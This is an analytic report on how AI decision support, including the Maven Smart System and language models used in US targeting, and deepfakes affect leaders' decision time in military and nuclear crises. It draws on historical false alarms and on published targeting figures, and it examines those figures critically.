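# AI, Shrinking Decision Time and Deepfakes in Military Crises

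## How leaders decide in a military crisis and how long they have

A military crisis is a period when a government believes that an adversary may be about to use force, or that it may soon have to use force itself, and when some of its options will expire. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to combine intelligence, find targets and draft responses faster than human staffs can, and critics fear that this will leave leaders less time to judge before someone uses force. Over the same years, false video, audio and satellite images have become cheap to produce, so a leader who is short of time may also doubt whether the evidence is real. Leaders had little time to judge long before these changes. Their time is shortest, and best documented, in nuclear warning, where declassified papers trace several false alarms.

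AI decision support is software that sorts intelligence, identifies targets or proposes options while a human formally decides. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes it from autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to pass for a real recording. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warns that adversaries could use deepfakes to fabricate statements by political or military leaders during a crisis.

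### Who decides, and what reaches them

In every major nuclear power, a national leader probably has to approve any decision to move, brandish or use nuclear weapons, or to delegate the authority to do so. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022) make this judgement in *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, a study from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In conventional operations, political leaders decide whether to start, widen or stop hostilities, but commanders approve individual strikes within the limits those leaders set.

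Durkalec and colleagues describe leaders as relying on information and advice from warning systems, intelligence agencies, military personnel on the ground, advisers, commanders and outside experts. They expect leaders to deliberate more when there is more time, and a little even when there is almost none. They also expect leaders to rely partly on plans that staffs have prepared, since forces need to know in advance which targets they can reach and with what. A leader under pressure is therefore likely to choose from only a few options.

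In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated a run of false alarms and described how a warning was passed up towards the American president. Satellites first detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and minutes later ground radars picked up the missile itself. Heat and radar reflection are different physical effects, so one could be used to check the other, which is called dual phenomenology. Computers processed the data and sent the results to four command posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

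If the data look threatening or merely ambiguous, the duty officers confer. In 1980 the procedure had three levels:

- A missile display conference brought the command posts together to evaluate a signal. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether a threat was present.
- A threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and ordered first steps to help forces survive.
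- A missile attack conference brought in all senior personnel, including the president.

In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences across 1979 and the first half of 1980. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Officers filtered out nearly all warnings before they reached the president, which spared presidents many false alarms but also meant that a president would join the conference late in a real attack.

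Escalation is a widening or worsening of a conflict, through more weapons, more territory or kinds of target that both sides had previously spared. Durkalec and colleagues identify five nuclear decisions that a leader may face as a regional war escalates: whether to send or answer nuclear signals, whether to use a few nuclear weapons, how to respond if the adversary does, whether to expand those first attacks, and whether to go to all-out nuclear war. Inadvertent escalation results from deliberate acts, but nobody intends the escalation itself. For example, one side might bomb a radar to protect its aircraft, and the other might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

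Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears attack. It depends heavily on whether each side trusts its forces to survive a first blow. A government that lacks this trust may turn to launch on warning, which means launching nuclear forces on sensor evidence of an attack, before the incoming weapons land. Specialists disagree about how far the United States relies on this option, and proposals to abandon it depend on the answer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, cites Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who held that an option to launch under attack entered American war plans in the late 1970s and weakened older safeguards that had required confirmation of a strike. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven, a defence website, cites former nuclear officers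 who say that the country would in almost any case ride out an attack before responding.

### The arithmetic of decision time

Available time is the time between the first sign of a threat and the moment after which an option is lost. A leader gets only part of it. Decision time is what remains for judgement once the other steps have taken their share:

decision time = available time − (detection + assessment + briefing + transmission + execution)

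In a baseline example with invented but plausible durations, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Sensors and computers take two minutes to register the launch, command posts take four to compare the data with a second sensor, and officials take five to reach the leader and explain the situation. Sending and authenticating an order takes three minutes, and crews need five to carry it out. That leaves the leader 30 − (2 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 5) = 11 minutes to decide.

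The leader gets only the time left over after the other steps, so small changes in flight time or in those steps can greatly affect it. If the flight time falls from 30 minutes to 20, decision time falls from 11 minutes to one. If the briefing instead overruns by three minutes, the leader loses more than a quarter of those 11 minutes. Decision-time compression is any such loss, whether an adversary imposes it, for instance by deploying faster missiles such as hypersonic weapons, or the leader's own side chooses it.

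The subtraction is simplified in two ways. Real staffs overlap the steps, so an adviser can begin the briefing while radar operators are still checking. More importantly, the time available depends on the option, even within the same attack. The option of firing land-based missiles from their silos ends at about the time the attacking warheads arrive. Submarines at sea can still retaliate after that, so a president willing to wait and use them has no 30-minute deadline.

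Published estimates for the first term vary with the missile and the sensor that detects it. Most of the estimates below describe the American system of the 1960s and 1970s, but the basic flight time has not changed. Amoroso and colleagues still put the time from launch to impact at under 30 minutes.

| What the figure measures | Minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile, launch to impact | about 30 | Hart and Goldwater |
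| Warning of missile launches from infrared satellites | 25–30 | National Security Archive |
| Warning from the early-1960s ballistic missile radars | about 15 | National Security Archive |
| Warning of a missile from a submarine off the North American coast | 3–7 | National Security Archive |
| President's time to order retaliation, as a senior adviser understood it | 3–7 | National Security Archive |

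The last figure comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a White House aide in those years and later director of the CIA. It is well below the baseline of 11 minutes. For submarine-launched missiles, with 15 minutes available and the same 19 minutes of other steps, the formula gives minus four minutes. Time runs out before anyone can choose the option unless the staff shorten or skip something. Hart and Goldwater added that such missiles could destroy much of the warning and command system, so it might work in full for only a short time.

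At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, into a conference call. Odom (1979) described the call to Brzezinski in a memorandum written the same day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. One of three radars on the West Coast indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered calling in Brzezinski and the secretary of defense but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. According to Hart and Goldwater, the radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom noted that the White House switchboard could have put the president on the line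 instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for anyone to decide confidently. The warning could be passed on almost immediately that night, but there was too little time to assess it.

Governments have long coped with short decision times by letting officers take protective steps before any leader decides. Bomber crews start their engines, for example, and airborne command posts take off. These steps give leaders more time, because aircraft already in the air can still be used if their bases are attacked. Adversaries can also see them. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked after the American false alarms of 1980 whether Soviet duty officers might read an American alert as a threat and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out.

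Software could in principle shorten assessment, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt that this would give leaders much more time. A system that is highly accurate on average can still report a missile that is not there, so when the stakes are nuclear somebody has to check. In the illustrative baseline, cutting assessment from four minutes to one raises decision time from 11 minutes to 14. Spending three minutes checking the machine's answer brings decision time back to 11, and spending five reduces it to nine. This argument applies even to very good software, as long as nobody can tell in advance which of its answers is the rare wrong one. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, expects only marginal gains from AI in attack warning, because physics constrains the task and faster processing does not slow the missile.

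### Hours, days and chosen speed

Most crises give leaders more time than a decision to launch on warning. Shanahan contrasts launch on warning, where leaders may have only minutes, with scenarios in which they have days or weeks to deliberate. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade six days after learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Even a nuclear decision may come at the end of a slow sequence of events. Durkalec and colleagues report a growing consensus that nuclear war is most likely to result from the escalation of a regional conventional conflict, although the decision points during that escalation could follow one another closely.

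When leaders have hours or days to decide, the deadline is often political. An ultimatum may be about to expire, an ally may demand an answer, a secret may be about to reach the newspapers, or the public may expect a response to an attack. Such deadlines can put a leader under heavy pressure, but the leader can move them, unlike a missile's flight time. Lower in the chain of command, some deadlines in conventional operations are also physical. A mobile rocket launcher may drive off within minutes, and the officer who wants to hit it has no control over when it leaves.

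Delay can also be useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting at which one panellist argued that responding slowly to possible nuclear escalation can calm it, because diplomatic and other human channels let governments move with more restraint. This is one participant's judgement and not a measured effect, but it runs against the assumption that a faster response is always better.

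Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. In nuclear early warning, time is inherently scarce because of the missile's flight time. In other settings, commanders induce the scarcity by pressing people to match the pace of a machine. Their example is the Israeli military's alleged use of AI systems to generate bombing targets in Gaza, as the magazines +972 and Local Call described it in 2023 and 2024. According to sources in those reports, superiors judged reviewers by how many targets they produced, and one source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The sources were anonymous, but their account illustrates how an organisation that rewards output can create time pressure the enemy has not imposed.

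Both physics and policy can limit a leader's time to decide. A missile's flight time is physically fixed, but a state's policy determines whether its leader must act before the missile lands. A state that plans to launch on warning has in that sense chosen part of its time pressure, while a state whose forces can survive a first strike can choose to wait.

### The NORAD alarm of 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, SAC headquarters and the National Military Command Center, all fed by NORAD's computers, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD alerted its interceptor force, and ten fighters took off. The airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president or the secretary of defense aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, adds that missile crews went to their highest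 alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft.

Officers then checked evidence that had not passed through the faulty display. Six minutes into the alarm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles. The group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also mentions calls to the radar sites, whose operators saw no attack. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. The illustrative baseline also allows six minutes for detection and assessment together. If the missile had come from a submarine close to the coast, the same check would have taken most or all of the warning time.

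The cause of the alarm is uncertain. According to the National Security Archive, engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation inexplicably passed into the live warning display. The Archive calls the usual story, in which a technician loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. GAO, which audits for Congress, reached a similar finding in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), which attributes the alarm to the inadvertent injection of test data into the operational system. NORAD's commander was more guarded. Hartinger (1980) told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to replicate the precise fault, and he left open whether human error, computer error or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the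 alarm, it built a test facility away from the live system.

Accounts also conflict over who in Washington knew. According to Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980, when a failed computer chip sent SAC and the Pentagon more false reports of attack.

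Two details support the June date. Hart and Goldwater time the first false signal of that night at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the faulty chip put the digit 2 in place of zeros in the missile count, which could produce a figure such as 2,200. But Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which points to November. The date also affects whether defence officials described the November alert accurately. In a newspaper story now listed as NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), they said that they had treated it sceptically and had not found it urgent enough to notify top leaders. That statement was misleading if Brzezinski's call came in November, but it may have been true if the call came in June.

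Judgements of the danger also differ. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June 1980 alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because the people in the system evaluated the bad data correctly. In testimony to Congress in 1985, GAO said the same run of false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter on 14 November 1979 that the first of these warnings was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington did not reply until 4 December, when it called his message inaccurate and unacceptable.

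Lin uses the episode to show a limit of AI. Software inside the warning system could not have recognised the test data as a test, because the information that it was a test existed only outside the system. The simulated attack was designed to look real. People exposed it only because they thought to check sensors that the simulation had not affected.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

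On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the bunker where the Soviet military monitored its early-warning satellites, when an alarm sounded. The system indicated one American missile, then another, and finally five, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), which retells a 1999 Washington Post account.

Petrov had to tell his superiors what the signal meant. His training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, but the warning showed only five. Soviet ground radar had not confirmed the satellite warning, though it could have detected a missile only later in its flight. Within minutes, by his later account, he telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm, though he had no proof until time passed and no missiles appeared. The algorithm that classified the satellite signals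 had made the mistake, which most accounts attribute to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Specialists in Soviet forces have challenged the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The claim assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on the satellites' evidence, but these specialists argue that Moscow had built its forces to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, and would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory. The alarm also went up the chain of command automatically. At least three more command centres would have assessed it, and the General Staff could do no more than issue a preliminary order that readied the forces without firing anything. Other analysts answer that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020),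 from a Russian research institute, also questions the heroic account. The date is slightly uncertain too, since one semi-official Russian history puts the episode in July.

Petrov's judgement still deserves credit. He did not know what his superiors would do with a confirmed alarm, and the system's designers took pride in having computers make the assessment. But if the sceptics are right, the main safeguard that night was a posture that did not require anyone to decide in minutes, and his judgement was an additional safeguard.

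### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the aurora. According to the US European Command (EUCOM) history page, it flew north on a steep path, reached 1,453 kilometres and passed through a corridor from American missile silos in North Dakota to Moscow. Russian radar crews saw an object that behaved like a Trident missile from an American submarine. The scientists had notified neighbouring countries, but the launch caught Russian leaders by surprise.

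Russia put nuclear forces on alert, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase through which he could authorise a launch. He, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff activated their briefcases during the rocket's flight, which lasted about 20 minutes. As the radar track lengthened, it showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, notes that in some American accounts the Russians recognised "within minutes" that the rocket posed no threat.

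The most disputed point in the three cases is how close this one came to war. *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* (2026) reports that a former CIA official called it the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. It also reports that many Russians dismissed Yeltsin's announcement about the briefcase as bravado meant to draw attention from the war in Chechnya. The day after the launch, Yeltsin had told the Interfax news agency that somebody had perhaps decided to test Russia because the media kept calling its army weak. According to Russia Matters, Pavel Podvig, an authority on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the danger has been seriously exaggerated. The sources agree that the briefcase reached Yeltsin but differ over whether he came close to using it.

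The political setting limits what one can infer from these cases. In 1995 Moscow had no quarrel with Washington that made a surprise attack likely, so it had reason to doubt the radar. Accounts of 1979 differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists says low tension made officers sceptical, while the National Security Archive says relations had already worsened over the previous year. The Archive also summarises a warning by Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan that the same false alerts could have gone worse during a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation. In 1983 relations were poor, but no war was under way. None of the three cases shows how officers would respond to an alarm in the middle of a regional war between nuclear powers, when they would already expect an attack.

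## What AI decision support speeds up

Software can shorten several of the steps that use up a leader's time, especially detection, assessment and briefing. Armed forces have gone furthest with this in conventional targeting, where the "kill chain" runs from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The best-described example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

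Speed can mean how long the targeting process takes for one target, or how many targets it handles in a day. A staff that needs two hours per target can strike ten times as many by working on ten times as many at once, though each still takes two hours. Most of the published figures for Maven are counts of targets per day or per hour, so they are weak evidence of how long anyone spent on a particular target.

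### One target through the kill chain

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. The project led to two tools with similar names (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘unchained’*, 2025). NGA Maven analyses images for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies the US government with intelligence from satellite and aerial pictures. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, puts detections from such images on a single map with other intelligence and reports on friendly units. Most of the following description of how it works comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank that reviewed unpublished Palantir documents.

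Suppose the target is a mobile rocket launcher parked beside a road. A satellite or drone first has to photograph it, and software can speed up the request for a picture. Speaking as the NGA's director, Whitworth (2025) said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that a simpler interface had cut the time to write such a request from 60 minutes to five in tests during two exercises. This doesn't shorten the wait for a satellite to pass overhead or a drone to fly there.

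Computer-vision software then searches the picture and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher. Human analysts had fallen furthest behind at this step. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Software now searches the images first, and analysts check what it flags. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted 40 per cent more imagery in a year with the software's help, a modest gain given that volume. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven has achieved accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance, but the agency is assessing its own product. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, soldiers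 said that one algorithm had worked less well when the weather changed.

An analyst must next establish whether the boxed object is a launcher, whose it is, and whether US forces may lawfully attack it. Staff used to gather the evidence from unconnected systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said his colleagues had spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On that estimate, if software did all the gathering, a 100-minute job would take three minutes, and the analyst would have as much time for analysis as before. Whether analysts get more time to think depends on how many more targets their commanders expect from them.

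Language models are a more recent addition to this step. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report citing unnamed people familiar with the programme. They said that the Maven Smart System, working with Anthropic's Claude model, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, given exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. CSIS adds that such models can look for patterns across thousands of separate detections.

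If the launcher passes these checks, the software ranks the aircraft, guns or missiles that could hit it, based on time to strike, distance and fuel, and an operator picks one. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people had previously moved detections by hand among eight or nine systems. An officer told C4ISRNET, a military technology outlet, that a "target pass" now took under a minute. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* says it used to take 12 hours but gives no source for the figure.

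The request then goes up the chain of command. Software transmits the evidence, but a person makes the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, said on 11 March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI could reduce tasks that took hours and sometimes days to seconds. His statement opens a report on military decision support from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Cooper did not say how long the human decision took. CSIS, which follows a target from detection to strike, does not say how long approval takes either, although a commander exercises judgement at this step.

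Once a commander approves the strike, its speed depends on physics and logistics, such as how long an aircraft takes to reach the target. Planned air attacks follow a slower routine, in which American staffs take 72 hours to prepare each day's sorties. CSET thinks AI could allow them to revisit this timetable, but found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which units keep in their own PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets.

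After the strike, analysts look at new pictures to judge whether it destroyed the launcher. The Maven Smart System displays the video and stores the assessments, and the Post's sources said it also analyses the results. A sensor has to record the site again first, so the limits on collection apply again.

Whitworth said that in a recent exercise, one unit's targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. He did not name the unit. Press accounts of the Iran war differ. IBTimes Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* describes a fall from days to minutes, while NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* describes a fall from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. IBTimes Australia also notes that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had not detailed what commercial AI did in it.

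### Where the published figures come from

The claim that Maven produces 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour began as a goal. Probasco reported in August 2024, citing unnamed interviewees, that army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. Whitworth still called this a "new vision" in a May 2025 speech. Tom's Hardware, citing The Register, another technology site, later reported that he had told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour.

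He may have announced a new result, but the article appears to confuse dates. It gives Maven more than 20,000 users, which was Whitworth's figure for May 2025. A Pentagon official later gave a figure of 50,000 for January 2026. In a copy of the article on SoylentNews, he also promises fully machine-generated intelligence by June 2026, although he had described it as already in circulation in June 2025. The simplest explanation is that someone moved his 2025 remarks forward by a year and reported a goal as an existing capability.

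Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, gives a much lower estimate in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, which averages 208 an hour. A staff might exceed that average for an hour, so 1,000 in an hour can't be ruled out, but Manson's figure doesn't support a sustained rate that high. Her book also quotes an unnamed NGA official who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. The rise from 1,000 to 5,000 is also fivefold, so the two statements may not be independent.

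The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 also comes from Probasco, who wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Whitworth repeated the claim in almost the same words, CSIS quotes her passage, and CSET cites her for it, so these sources do not independently confirm it. She does not define performance there, and it might mean targets per hour, time per target or accuracy. The conditions also differed greatly, since the 2003 cell worked in a war and the corps worked in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Cukor's 97 per cent makes a large saving in clerical labour easy to believe, but the comparison does not establish that 20 people can exercise the judgement of 2,000.

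The figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war is better supported as a count of targets struck than as a measure of AI's contribution. Kane and Chaudhry trace it to the Washington Post in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Later totals are compatible with it. Stanley said that US forces had struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), CSIS found that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Some accounts describe the 13,000 as strikes and others as targets. These counts can differ because one target can take several strikes.

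Maven's contribution is harder to establish. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies a baseline of about 100 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry write that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003, which implies somewhat under 500 a day, long before Maven existed. The two baselines must measure different things. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range.

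The first day is also weak evidence of how quickly staffs can judge targets. The Post's sources said that Maven had generated hundreds of possible targets while planners were still preparing for a possible attack, so staffs could have examined many of them well before the strikes began. Striking 1,000 targets from a prepared list in a day takes difficult coordination, but it does not require anyone to find, identify and approve 1,000 new targets that day.

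Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, as telling the DefenseTalks conference on 22 September 2026 that about 50,000 people had used Maven in January and that the number was now over 100,000. The January figure fits Palantir's earlier claim that the number of users was doubling every six months, since 20,000 users in May 2025 would have become about 50,000 by January at that rate. Growth then slowed slightly, to one doubling in eight months. All of these numbers come from the Pentagon or its contractor. They measure how widely the system has spread, and many of the new users may not use it for targeting, since ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses.

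### How long a reviewer can look

These rates limit the time that people can spend on each target. If staff review everything that the software recommends, then

seconds per recommendation = reviewers on duty × 3,600 ÷ recommendations per hour

At 1,000 recommendations an hour, a single reviewer has 3.6 seconds for each, or 72 seconds if 20 reviewers split the work. The table applies the same calculation to the other rates. The team size of 20 comes from the army exercises, and the daily rates assume that 20 people are on duty around the clock, which would take 60 people in eight-hour shifts.

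| Rate | One reviewer | 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour, the army's goal | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 5,000 a day, Manson's figure | 17 seconds | 5 min 46 s |
| 1,000 a day, as struck on the first day in Iran | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 342 a day, the average over 38 days in Iran | 4 min 13 s | 84 minutes |

The last two rows count only targets that US forces struck. Reviewers presumably saw more candidates, so they would have had less time for each than the table shows. The gap between the first row and the last is still wide. The goal of 1,000 an hour would leave a person little time to check anything, while the pace of the actual campaign could have allowed careful review with enough reviewers.

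Reviewers can also spend more time on some recommendations than on others. Twenty people have 72,000 seconds between them in an hour. If they dismiss 900 recommendations in ten seconds each, they have 63,000 seconds left for the other 100, or ten and a half minutes apiece. This is reasonable when the bad recommendations are obvious, but a quick look will not reveal the error in one that looks good. For example, the software may have the right building but years-old information about who uses it.

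Managers can also set the review time per target and size the team to match. The anonymous Israeli source who spent about 20 seconds on each target could have cleared 180 an hour, so six reviewers working at that pace would keep up with 1,000 targets an hour. At ten minutes per target, the same flow would need 167 reviewers. A force that cuts its targeting cell from 2,000 people to 20 while raising its output is in effect choosing the shorter review.

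Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, though he could see little of why the software had picked them. This is one man's experience, and Manson does not say how many of the targets were wrong. His behaviour is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

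Outside evidence on accuracy is scarcer than evidence on volume. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. The investigation associates the introduction of AI with increased harm, though the timing alone does not show that the software caused the increase. The version of Maven used in Somalia was also an early one, from years before the language models. Kane and Chaudhry worry about those newer models because, they argue, the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity to test them to match the pace of adoption. Its strategy calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and in May 2026 it went from one approved supplier on its most secret networks to eight.

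### Options in seconds and intelligence without analysts

The Pentagon wants to speed up more than targeting. On 25 June 2026 it unveiled Agent Network, a set of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Edwards (2026) writes in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into structured options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon says that humans will keep authority over targeting decisions. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* names the regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe as partners and lists predictive targeting among the first uses.

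"Within seconds" is a specification for Agent Network, which had not yet undergone operational tests when the Pentagon announced it. Agent Network is one of seven "pace-setting projects", and the Pentagon had set a July deadline for their first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

If the agents work as intended, they will shorten the time a commander waits for staff to draft options. Smaller tools already appear to save drafting time. An army captain said in November 2026 that an agent built for the football World Cup had cut the time for a routine incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The commander must still read the options, ask what they leave out and consider how the enemy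 will respond, and getting the options sooner does not make that response easier to predict. What an enemy will do is irreducibly uncertain, according to another CSET report, on the limits of decision support, and data on war are too scarce for software to learn from it as it learns from other subjects.

The NGA has removed people from some of its production altogether. In June 2025 Whitworth told a technology conference in Washington that the agency was now sending out intelligence labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He said that "no human hands" took part in producing or distributing it (Freedberg, 2025). The label shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the result or did both. Whitworth said that combatant commanders, the secretary of defense and the president needed to know this to judge the risk and ask further questions.

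The label is a sensible precaution, but it shifts the work of checking from analysts to readers. An analyst who checks an image before release does so once for every reader. Without that check, each reader must decide whether to trust the product or send questions back, and a president has less time for this than an analyst does. As with missile warning, checking could use up the time that the software saved. Whitworth said that in targeting and warning a human might still need to double-check.

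China has declared similar ambitions. Its 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and the Communist Party's 2022 congress report called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. Neither document reports how fast Chinese staffs find targets or prepare options. The American figures cannot be used to estimate Chinese speeds, because much of Maven's reported gain came from connecting particular American systems that had not worked together before.

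### Striking targets and deciding on war

All of these times and rates describe the work of analysts, targeting cells and military commanders, not how long a president or prime minister took to decide anything. Officials use the word "decision" for both, so the difference is easy to miss. When the army speaks of 1,000 decisions an hour, it means accepting or rejecting individual targets within a campaign that political leaders have already ordered. Those leaders may make only a few decisions to start, widen or stop the fighting in a whole war.

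Faster staff work could still affect such decisions. One of the Post's sources said that Maven and Claude had let commanders go from weeks of battle planning to making operational decisions in near real time. A president who used to wait weeks for a workable plan may now have one almost immediately. He could use those weeks to deliberate with a better picture of what an attack would involve, or order the attack sooner. Both are plausible, and a count of targets per day cannot show which happened in February 2026.

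Leaders may also mistake the speed of strikes for progress in the war. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that the targeting systems serve mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. They do not assess whether more strikes bring victory, and he thinks leaders have conflated hitting more targets with winning. His argument does not depend on the software being faulty, and former officials told O'Connor that it had largely performed as programmed. US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, but nearly nine months after President Trump ordered the attack, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded.

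## Whether speed on one side shortens the other side's time

Critics of military AI often argue that when one side speeds up, the other side has less time to think. The argument has four steps:

1. AI lets one side act sooner.
2. The other side knows this, or fears it.
3. Waiting therefore becomes more costly for the other side.
4. The other side responds by deciding sooner, or by delegating the decision in advance to officers or machines.

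The conclusion needs all four steps. Researchers have tested them only in pieces, mostly with small wargames and calculations about missile flight.

### Faster staff work and the deadline

In the illustrative 30-minute baseline, a one-minute assessment leaves the leader 14 minutes to decide instead of 11. If the adversary then finds a way of attacking that halves the available time to 15 minutes, the option expires before the leader can consider it, because the other steps take 16 minutes even with the faster assessment.

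| Available time | Decision time, 4-minute assessment | Decision time, 1-minute assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 11 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 27 minutes | 8 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 15 minutes | none (4 minutes short) | none (1 minute short) |

Faster staff work therefore gives the leader more time if the deadline stays the same. In this example, the leader has less time than at the start only if the deadline moves more than three minutes earlier.

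The adversary's staff work, however fast, shortens the leader's available time only if it makes that time start later or end sooner. An attack prepared quickly may give fewer early signs, so warning comes later. Software may also help the adversary find forces that used to be safe in hiding, so the leader has less time to use them.

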